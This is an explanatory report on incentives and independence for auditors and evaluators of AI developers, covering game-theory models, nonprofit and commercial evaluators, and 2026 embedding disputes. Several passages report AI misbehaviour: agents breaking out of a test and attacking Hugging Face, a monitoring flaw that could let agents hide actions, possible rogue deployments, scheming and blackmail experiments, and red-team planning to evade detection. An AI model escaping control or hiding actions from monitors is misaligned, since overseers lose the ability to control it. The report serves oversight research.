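Defenders of client-paid auditing often argue that auditors have to protect their credibility because it is all they have to sell. This argument is most convincing when the people who rely on the report can punish the client for using a bad auditor. Investors can pay less for the client's shares, which gives the client a reason to hire an auditor they trust. Drivers gain nothing from an honest emissions test because other people breathe most of the pollution, so a garage known for accuracy would probably lose customers. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but overall the old market rewarded leniency.

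A German scandal provides good evidence that an auditor's reputation can matter. In 2002 it emerged that ComROAD, a technology company audited by KPMG, had invented most of its sales. Joseph Weber, Michael Willenborg and Jieying Zhang report in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (2008) that shares in KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3 per cent around the main revelations, after adjusting for the market, and that more clients than usual left KPMG. German law largely protected auditors from shareholders' lawsuits, so the threat of being sued cannot explain much of this reaction. Similar studies of Andersen's clients reach different conclusions about how much of the clients' losses came from Andersen's disgrace and how much from unrelated news.

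ComROAD's fraud came to light within a few years, and anyone could see that its auditor should have noticed missing customers. Safety failures are often harder to trace. In the running example (invented figures, in millions of dollars), skipping the safety measures raises the probability of an accident by only 2 percentage points. Even if an accident happens, the public may not learn that the auditor missed a violation. The auditor may also discount a loss that lies years away. The earlier formula for the required accident loss therefore needs two more terms, and the auditor's reputation must be worth at least

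(B + c / (u × d)) / (rise in accident probability × chance of blame × discount for delay).

The table shows the result for an auditor that has B = 0 and knows that the firm is violating.

| Rise in accident probability | Chance that the auditor gets the blame | Present value of each dollar lost later | Reputation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 50% | $1.00 | 20 |
| 2 points | 100% | $1.00 | 250 |
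| 2 points | 50% | $1.00 | 500 |
| 2 points | 50% | $0.50 | 1,000 |

A reputation of modest value is enough to make an auditor behave well when the hazard it audits soon causes visible harm. When accidents are rare, delayed and ambiguous, the reputation must be worth 50 times as much. If reports also drive away clients, so that B is 3, the figure in the last row rises to 1,600.

Reputation also disciplines auditors and rating agencies less when the law requires firms to buy their services. A company that must have an audit or a rating will pay for one that few people trust, as long as the regulator accepts it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three largest rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Standard & Poor's and Moody's together paid more than $2 billion to settle government claims over those ratings. The three agencies still account for more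 than 90 per cent of outstanding ratings in the United States.

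## Ways of paying AI auditors, compared in models

Auditors in the Gujarat experiment earned more when independent measurements agreed with theirs. A government that wanted honest audits of AI systems could pay auditors the same way, pay them for every violation they find, or leave it to customers to avoid companies with weak auditors. Researchers have compared such options in models, several of them by The Anh Han of Teesside University in England and his co-authors. These models use evolutionary game theory, in which people occasionally copy someone who earns more instead of working out their best strategy. The researchers calculate which behaviours are common in the long run.

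### Auditors who move first

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a government that requires every AI company to have a private auditor but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. The journal version (Bova et al., 2024) adds tests of how far the results depend on the assumptions.

Each auditor first chooses between high and low quality. A high-quality auditor pays for the tools and staff to evaluate the newest systems, and in the main example it detects an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time. A low-quality auditor saves that money and detects no unsafe companies. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before choosing safe or unsafe development.

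In a model by Bova and colleagues, pairs of companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. In the main example, an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that would wipe out its gains. If the auditor catches an unsafe company, that company must slow to half the safe speed. Without auditors, companies would develop safely only if the risk of disaster were above about 78 per cent, although as a group they would be better off developing safely at any risk above 33 per cent. Bova and colleagues call the range between these two figures the dilemma zone, where audits could help.

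### Why bounties fail

In the model, a bounty for each unsafe company caught completely fails to reward good auditors, although it means the government pays only for results. Companies behave safely when they see that their auditor is good, so a good auditor who has bought expensive tools has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. The companies that misbehave have bad auditors, who don't notice.

The government could instead pay every auditor and take the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. Bova and colleagues call this a "vigilant" incentive. The table applies their payoff formulas to their main example, in which a good auditor loses 1 without government money and a bad one breaks even. The bounty and the withdrawable payment are both 1.2.

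| How companies behave | Good auditor, bounty | Bad auditor, bounty | Good auditor, withdrawable payment | Bad auditor, withdrawable payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

When companies adjust to their auditor, as in the first row, a good auditor loses 1 under the bounty scheme, however large the bounty. If bad auditors could catch an occasional violator, a bounty would favour them, because only their clients would be breaking the rules. In the simulations with bounties, auditors stop investing in quality and companies behave as they would with no auditors.

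Auditors who run out of real violations may also exaggerate or invent some, a problem Polinsky and Shavell found with rewards for inspectors. Bova et al. warn that a rating system can act as a bounty if auditors win future work by catching violations. They don't extend this criticism to the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. A company offers these voluntarily and usually isn't punished for the flaws reported, so it has no reason to avoid good researchers. If a regulator began to punish companies based on these reports, they would have a reason to avoid good researchers.

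### Paying every auditor and taking the money back

A good auditor in the first row of the table earns r_h + g, where r_h is its profit before government money and g is the payment. A bad auditor earns r_l + g × p_l², where r_l is its profit and p_l is its chance of detecting an unsafe company. The square is there presumably because the auditor has to catch both companies in the race to keep its money. Being good therefore pays if

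g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

With r_l = 0, r_h = −1 and p_l = 0, the payment has to be more than 1, so 1.2 is enough. The payment would have to be larger if bad auditors caught some unsafe companies, because they would then sometimes keep it. If they caught half, it would have to be above 1.33.

In the simulations, a payment of 1.2 makes good auditing common in the dilemma zone and reduces but doesn't eliminate unsafe development there. When every auditor is good, a company that is always safe does exactly as well as one that adjusts to its auditor, so companies can drift into always being safe. An auditor then earns 1.2 instead of 0.2 if it cuts quality, and this slower form of the commitment problem brings unsafe companies back.

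Bova et al. also tried combining the two schemes. Good auditing collapsed when a fifth of the money went on bounties, but a share of 10 per cent did little damage. The collapse probably happened because spending a fifth of the total of 1.2 on bounties left a withdrawable payment of 0.96, just under the required 1. With a larger total, good auditing might have survived the same mixture.

In the simulations, auditing works less well with 10 AI companies than with 50, because behaviour in a small group depends more on chance. This weakens the case for relying on the scheme at the frontier of AI, where only a few companies compete.

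### Slowing down the wrong companies

Audits can also slow down companies that ought to take a risk because the danger is small and the gain in speed is large. Bova and colleagues call this over-regulation. Purely as an illustration, they suppose that unsafe development of large language models carries a risk of about 50 per cent and is about four times as fast as safe development. At that speed, companies as a group benefit from safety only if the risk is above 75 per cent, so audits would mostly do harm.

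Larger payments make this worse because they keep auditors investing in quality even where companies ignore them. Bova et al. report this effect at a payment of 2, but the formulas behind the table imply that it requires about 2.8.

Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government regulator that detects violations equally well. Unlike the auditors, the government regulator ends unsafe development throughout the dilemma zone. But it over-regulates far more, because it keeps punishing companies where private auditors would have given up. For this reason, they count the auditors' ability to fail as an advantage.

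This conclusion depends on how the model measures social welfare. The basic version adds up the companies' own gains and leaves out harm to anyone else. Once the model includes large harms to outsiders, for example a fifth as large as society's benefit from having the technology early, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. The comparison also assumes that the government regulator always does high-quality work and is never tempted to save the cost of monitoring.

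### Clients who leave and misses that nobody discovers

The payoffs leave out the business an auditor loses if a client leaves because the auditor is too good. Bova et al. expect companies to pay more to auditors who will judge them favourably, but their main model fixes the cost of high quality at 1. If high quality also costs the auditor B in lost business, r_h falls to −1 − B and the payment must exceed 1 + B. A payment of 1.2 therefore works only while B is below 0.2. An auditor with a contract worth 10 would reach that limit if high quality raised its chance of losing the contract by 2 percentage points.

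Bova et al. argue, without modeling capture, that a company would find it harder to collude with many auditors than with one regulator. This is true if the company has to satisfy all of them. But the government in their model requires only that each company work with at least one auditor, so a company that can choose its auditor needs to find only one who is lenient.

The scheme also relies on the government to discover what auditors miss. The model assumes that it always does. If it discovers only some misses, a bad auditor often keeps its money, and the payment has to exceed

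(r_l − r_h + B) / (chance of discovery × (1 − p_l²)).

| Chance that the government discovers a miss | Payment needed if B = 0 | Payment needed if B = 0.2 | Payment needed if B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 2% | 50 | 60 | 100 |

In the main example, an unsafe company has a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Even with a chance that high, a payment of 1.2 would be too small if the government learned of misses only from disasters. The last row is closer to this report's running example, in which the firm's skipped safety measures cause an accident one time in fifty.

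Bova and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the scheme needs a separate institution to monitor AI companies. Back-checks could do this job, but they are the part of the reform that Gujarat's officials promised and did not carry out.

Somebody has to pay for all this every year, even when every company complies. By contrast, Tsoy notes that auditing combined with fines needs no additional funds, though it reduces the profits from adopting AI and might slow its spread. Auditors may also stay out of a market where one missed violation could ruin them. Bova et al. find that a high enough penalty for auditors after a disaster drives out bad auditing except where risks are very low. But if good auditors also had to fear the penalty, perhaps nobody would offer audits.

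### When companies cannot see how good the audit will be

Bounties fail in this model because companies know how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. In the inspection game, the firm has to guess. Suppose the auditor in the running example (invented figures, in millions of dollars) doesn't care about accidents, so L is 0, but keeps the fine of 18 from every violator it catches. It inspects if

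u × 0.8 × 18 ≥ 4,

so violations settle at about 28 per cent. This bounty does nearly as well as the public-spirited regulator, under which 25 per cent of firms violate.

If firms could see the inspection rate in advance, the same auditor would profit most by keeping it just below 12.5 per cent, the rate that deters them from violating. At 12 per cent, every firm still violates and the auditor earns about 1.25 per firm after paying for its inspections, whereas at 13 per cent every firm complies and the auditor earns nothing to cover its costs.

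A bounty is therefore more promising if companies must settle their safety measures before they learn who will audit them. A government could arrange this by assigning auditors at random late in development. This arrangement would work less well if companies could guess the audit's quality from the pool of possible auditors or from the access auditors usually request.

### Users who can refuse the product

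In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi, Bova and colleagues add a third group, users, who can decline to adopt an AI system. Developers save 0.5 by breaking the safety rules but lose 1.5 if the regulator enforces them. The regulator receives 4 whenever a user adopts the system, whether or not it enforces the rules. It therefore always does better by not paying for enforcement, however harshly developers are punished.

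Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers, in effect a bounty, can make the rates of enforcement and safe development cycle endlessly. In one set of simulations, enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, and each catch brings in 1.5 after the cost of punishing the developer. When all users adopt the system, regulators do better by enforcing the rules if more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe if more than a third of regulators enforce. Each side therefore keeps reacting to the other, as in the inspection game. From some starting points, users instead stop adopting the technology, and regulators and developers both stop making an effort.

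Users can break the cycle by adopting a system only if its regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that doesn't enforce the rules then loses the 4 it would have earned. Like the withdrawable payment, this rewards the regulator when every developer complies, but here users do the withdrawing. If enforcement costs 0.5, it is worthwhile once an eighth of users adopt on these terms, and the simulations can reach full trust and safe development. If enforcement costs 5, users' caution isn't enough, because the regulator would spend more than the 4 it stands to lose.

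This works only if users know which regulators do their job. Alalawi and colleagues suggest keeping a register of AI models, so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system, and having evaluators register their planned tests in advance. But refusing a product protects only the people who would have used it, not outsiders it might harm. Alalawi and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation of their model, which is that developers cannot move to a more lenient regulator.

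In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the same game separately, each taking all three roles of user, developer and regulator. In single games, the option of trusting only reputable regulators made the GPT-4o players more trusting and compliant, but it led Mistral Large users to reject AI and developers to break the rules. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o developers and regulators cooperated less and less, while Mistral Large ones cooperated less at first and then recovered.

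Results that reverse when a different language model plays are weak evidence about how real regulators behave. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that training data influenced the models' choices, and warn against automating AI governance. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may play differently.

### An auditor that counts fines as income

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower kind of audit. Privacy laws in the European Union and China let people ask companies to delete their personal data, but a trained AI model may retain the influence of data the company has erased from its files. Removing that influence makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do it superficially. An auditor can test the model for that influence, but each test gives only a probable answer.

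Let ε measure how much of the data's influence the company leaves in the model. After m tests, the auditor detects the violation with probability 1 − e^(−m × ε). The auditor values both the fines it collects and the company's compliance. Its best number of tests is

ln(fine × ε / cost of a test) / ε,

or none at all if the fine times ε is less than the cost of a test, because the expected fines would not cover the expense. With an invented fine of 18 and a cost of 4 per test, the auditor runs 1.5 tests on average when ε is 1 and detects 78 per cent of violations. When ε is 3, it runs only 0.9 tests but detects 93 per cent, because careless deletion is easier to spot. The auditor may therefore do less testing as deletion requests increase, since Lin and colleagues find that companies respond to more requests by deleting less thoroughly.

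In equilibrium, the auditor always does some testing. This result matches the inspection game rather than the failure of bounties in Bova and colleagues, because the company here does not see the number of tests before it acts.

The main analysis leaves out false alarms, so it understates the risk of motivating auditors with fine revenue. If each test wrongly failed an innocent company 5 per cent of the time, and a single failure were enough for a fine, ten independent tests would result in fines for about 40 per cent of innocent companies. An auditor that valued the revenue would have little reason to correct these mistakes.

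An auditor that announces the number of tests in advance takes deterrence into account, while one that keeps the number secret ignores it, like any monitor that cannot commit. Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor does better by its own standards when it announces the number, and in their simulations the company gains too. Their formulas also imply that an auditor interested only in revenue would announce fewer tests than it would run in secret, because weaker deterrence leaves more violations to fine.

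## Who pays and staffs the evaluators of AI developers

METR, probably the best-known evaluator of AI developers, accepts no payment from the companies it assesses. It is a donor-funded nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI systems could escape human control. No developer can threaten to withhold a fee, which would otherwise be the obvious source of a dependence cost, B. But METR can examine an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access.

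### Donors, developers and taxpayers

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access and tokens, the units of model use that ordinary customers pay for. In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). Some of the new commitments may cover several years, so METR's annual budget has probably grown less than these figures suggest. Still, money is unlikely to be the main limit on METR's evaluations, because skilled people are scarcer and it has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

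Other nonprofits set similar limits on developer funding. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) refuses cash from developers of the most advanced models and from their executives, and it was not paid to audit Google DeepMind. It does accept credits for using six companies' models, including DeepMind's, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI, mentioned in an appeal to donors that developers had used its systems to align models such as Anthropic's Claude 4, and it listed endorsements from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Good relations with developers can therefore help an evaluator raise money even when none of it comes from developers.

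Commercial evaluators are closer to the client-paid auditors described in earlier sections. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators within Anthropic, and it pays Accenture directly. Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. In 2025 Scale AI, which mainly sells training data for AI, became the first outside company authorized to test models for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Developers who used its tests could choose whether to share the results with the government, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported.

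The main government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund them, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both as voluntary. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two flaws in it. Combined with another attack, the flaws let CAISI staff take control of the agent's computer about half the time.

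| | Nonprofits such as METR | Commercial firms such as Accenture | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | donors; developers give free access | the developer, other customers or investors | taxpayers |
| Who chooses the evaluator | the developer, for unreleased models | usually the developer | the government, if the developer agrees |
| Who grants access | the developer | the developer | the developer |
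| Who may publish | the evaluator, after the developer's redactions | depends on the contract | depends on the agreement |
| Where staff come from | often AI companies or other safety groups | consulting and technology | government, universities and AI companies |
| Main sources of B | future access and jobs | the contract, other business and jobs | future access, politics and jobs |

A nonprofit can also test a model after its release without the developer's permission. METR did this in 2025 with two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It had nothing to lose by displeasing DeepSeek, but it could not see how the company had trained the models or used them internally.

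### Dependence without payment

METR disclosed in one report that it had a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies" because it worked with unreleased models and used products without paying for all the computing power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the disclosure.

Even an evaluator that cares only about safety can have a large B. In the running example (invented figures, in millions of dollars), reporting a violation prevents 20 of expected harm. Suppose continued access would let the evaluator prevent another 100 over the next few years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that access by 10 percentage points, B is 10. At 20 points, B equals the harm the report would prevent, so the evaluator no longer gains by reporting. Because each inspection also costs 4, it stops inspecting at 15 points. This argument for silence fails if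 the evaluator would also stay silent about every later violation, because its access would then prevent no harm.

Access also limits how good an inspection can be. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. A standard SecureBio follows suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got four days. A deadline this short lowers the detection probability, d, even if no one tries to influence the verdict. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

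Evaluators can also depend on AI companies through their staff. Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years at OpenAI. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so her case gives little sign of loyalty to a former employer. But METR has disclosed that some people who worked on an evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it shares a research centre with some company staff. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time. An evaluator who still holds such shares could lose money by publishing a report that damages the company.

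The same people move between developers, evaluators and governments. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre that METR later split from, and led safety work at the US government's institute. He has now joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The Foundation says that, in his role as a senior technical adviser, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Recusal limits the conflict but removes an expert from the work. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before advising the British government on AI evaluation, told NPR that evaluators need expertise and will probably have crossed paths with company staff during their careers.

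### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The evaluators could publish their findings, although Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would follow.

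Outsiders had worked inside AI companies before the September pledges made such access a general promise. Anthropic had given employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester, for a METR report published in May 2026, spent three weeks at Anthropic imagining that he was an "evil Claude" and planning how to run AI agents there without getting caught.

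Some critics thought that embedding auditors in AI companies would itself weaken their independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". American nuclear inspectors also work on site, but the government employs and rotates them, and the plant cannot refuse them entry.

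By the end of September, Anthropic had announced its contract with Accenture. It was also talking to METR and other nonprofits, which planned to pilot parts of embedded evaluation with their own money. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding such work and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November and presented them as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House accord. It promised "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at enough length to compare the agreements.

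| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | six people for four months; OpenAI authorizes the employees they may speak to |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage in which a model learns from rewards | one run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
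| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | the internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the terms fell well short of employee-level access. The evaluators could not read the company's internal chat, and none of them had the task of checking whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments. The announcement also did not mention Altman's pledge.

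Goodfire has especially complicated ties to AI developers. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire turned down. Because Goodfire might one day be for sale, it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI as a possible buyer. It also has a reason to please Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

Within three weeks Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation as covering only part of one model's training and was not granting the access it had promised. OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He also said he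 was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks were still under way.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to judge who was right. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Still, Apollo complained openly during its pilot, which suggests fear of losing access had not silenced it. Its agreement also allowed it to explain the terms and limits publicly.

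### Conclusions without the evidence

Developers have been more willing to give evaluators access than to let them publish. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers found several flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that the researchers could not disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own authority. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

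METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, had a similar problem. It drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping to build them. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said "We redacted a lot" and admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

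His second reason has some merit, since publishing a method for faster AI could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But if the method is withheld, outsiders have to take the evaluator's word for its conclusions.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI tries to limit the problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding it merely dislikes, and Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo could therefore use an employee's warning to decide what to investigate, but might never be able to publish the warning as evidence.

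### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked the software company Hugging Face. METR had sent two employees and a contractor to help investigate, and said it took no payment from OpenAI for the report.

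Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said his managers no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committee, the three researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

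OpenAI gave a different account. It said that an investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI published no specifics, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, but it can also enforce such a rule selectively.

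KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni and Korbak feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, but it covered less than METR had proposed.

The dismissals could weaken oversight even if OpenAI was justified. An evaluator depends on employees to explain what records mean and to point out records it has not asked for. Chiodo said that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents are of little use without a guide. If employees think a helpful answer might get them fired, the evaluator needs more time to find a problem and is more likely to miss it. In the model, this fear raises the evaluator's c and lowers its d without changing its B.

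### The Forum's conditions and a critic's objections

Six days after Amodei's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that assess AI, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as well as the heads of several evaluators, who stood to gain from more demand for their work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five demands:

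- Evaluators should control their own reports. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
- Each company should host several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company's process for redacting them should have a time limit and serve only a few purposes, such as protecting security and privacy.
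- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, whose funding should be secure even after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic seems to conflict with the first demand. OpenAI restricts whom Apollo may talk to, so it doesn't meet the last one. The letter permits a flat fee from the developer because the fee doesn't depend on the findings. But if the developer also decides whether to renew the contract, the evaluator's future income may still depend on the findings, as DeAngelo's theory of financial auditors explains.

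The signatories cite AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, as one way to make such conditions routine. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about their access, time and conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use it, and one of these disclosures revealed SecureBio's missing days.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) rejects the Forum's claim to independence. Bak-Coleman traces links among the Forum's twelve members, AI companies, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Billionaires invest in AI companies and finance charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

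He says his point is about the structure and how it looks, not anyone's intentions, and he does not show that a donor changed a finding. Carpenter and Moss would count this as grounds for suspicion, not proof. The comparison with oil is also incomplete because many of these donors give money because they fear AI. A donor who owns shares in a developer may lose money when an evaluator reports a danger, but still want to know about it.

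After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum referred him to the AEF-1 standard. He replied with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), in which he argues that the standard is full of loopholes. AEF-1 includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Many scientific journals ask about the past few years instead, and one of his examples covers 48 months. He points out that one person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

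The wording Bak-Coleman quotes supports him on the specific question. But a general clause in AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and talks about a job would surely count. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. The fault is therefore mostly in the checklist, which lets a less scrupulous evaluator overlook such a conflict. Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict, since the person with the possible job offer still took part in the evaluation.

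Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from financially controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. The rival's shareholding would only have to be disclosed. The open letter is stricter, saying that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. Neither text would clearly exclude a minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire.

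Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 leaves out donors' stakes in AI companies and cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence an evaluator. The access problem is harder to fix, because an evaluator can disclose that it wants access again, but only a rule that takes that decision away from the developer would reduce what the evaluator stands to lose.

### What an evaluator loses by missing a danger

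For many evaluators, the accident loss L is mostly a matter of conscience and reputation. People who joined METR or Redwood because they think AI could be catastrophic would mind missing a warning sign, perhaps as much as the public would. Their organizations have much less to lose. In the running example, an evaluator with B = 0 must stand to lose at least 250 for an inspection to be worthwhile, even when the firm is certainly violating. Donors committed a total of 71 to METR over six months. The comparison is only illustrative, because the 250 rests on invented figures, but it shows why the staff's private motives matter so much.

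Evaluators can also avoid blame easily. An evaluator with four days and a narrow scope can truthfully say that it had no chance to find the problem. Listing these limits helps readers and should be standard practice, but it also lowers L, because few people will blame an evaluator for missing what it never claimed to have checked. A commercial evaluator such as Accenture has more clients to lose if it overlooks something serious. But the Enron case showed that the people who manage a single account may worry more about keeping it than about the firm's reputation.

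### Are published evaluations biased?

Public evidence does not yet show that evaluators go easy on developers. Several of their findings were unwelcome, such as the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concluded that AI agents inside the companies it examined plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It could have issued a vague approval instead.

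These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because outsiders can't count the dangers that evaluators softened, left out or never looked for. Some alarming findings may also suit a developer. Anthropic, for example, had been calling for slower AI development, and McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions about how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

Evaluators may also be biased towards alarm. In July 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that many studies of "scheming", which test whether a model will secretly pursue its own aims, relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated interpretations. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that in one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers repeatedly adjusted a scenario until a model resorted to blackmail. An evaluator whose donors worry about catastrophe may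 gain support by finding something frightening. For that evaluator, the donors' reaction makes B smaller or even negative, while the fear of losing access makes it larger.

Measuring either bias would require a second, independent check of the same model, like the back-checks in Gujarat. A rough substitute is to compare METR's tests done in partnership with developers with those done without any company involvement. But the models and METR's access to them also differed, and either could explain a difference in its verdicts. A better comparison would give two evaluators the same access to the same model, when only one of them hopes the developer will invite it back.

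## Laws and funding plans for AI auditors

AI developers can still refuse most of the evaluators who want to examine their models. From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, though they can choose their auditors. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The similar laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

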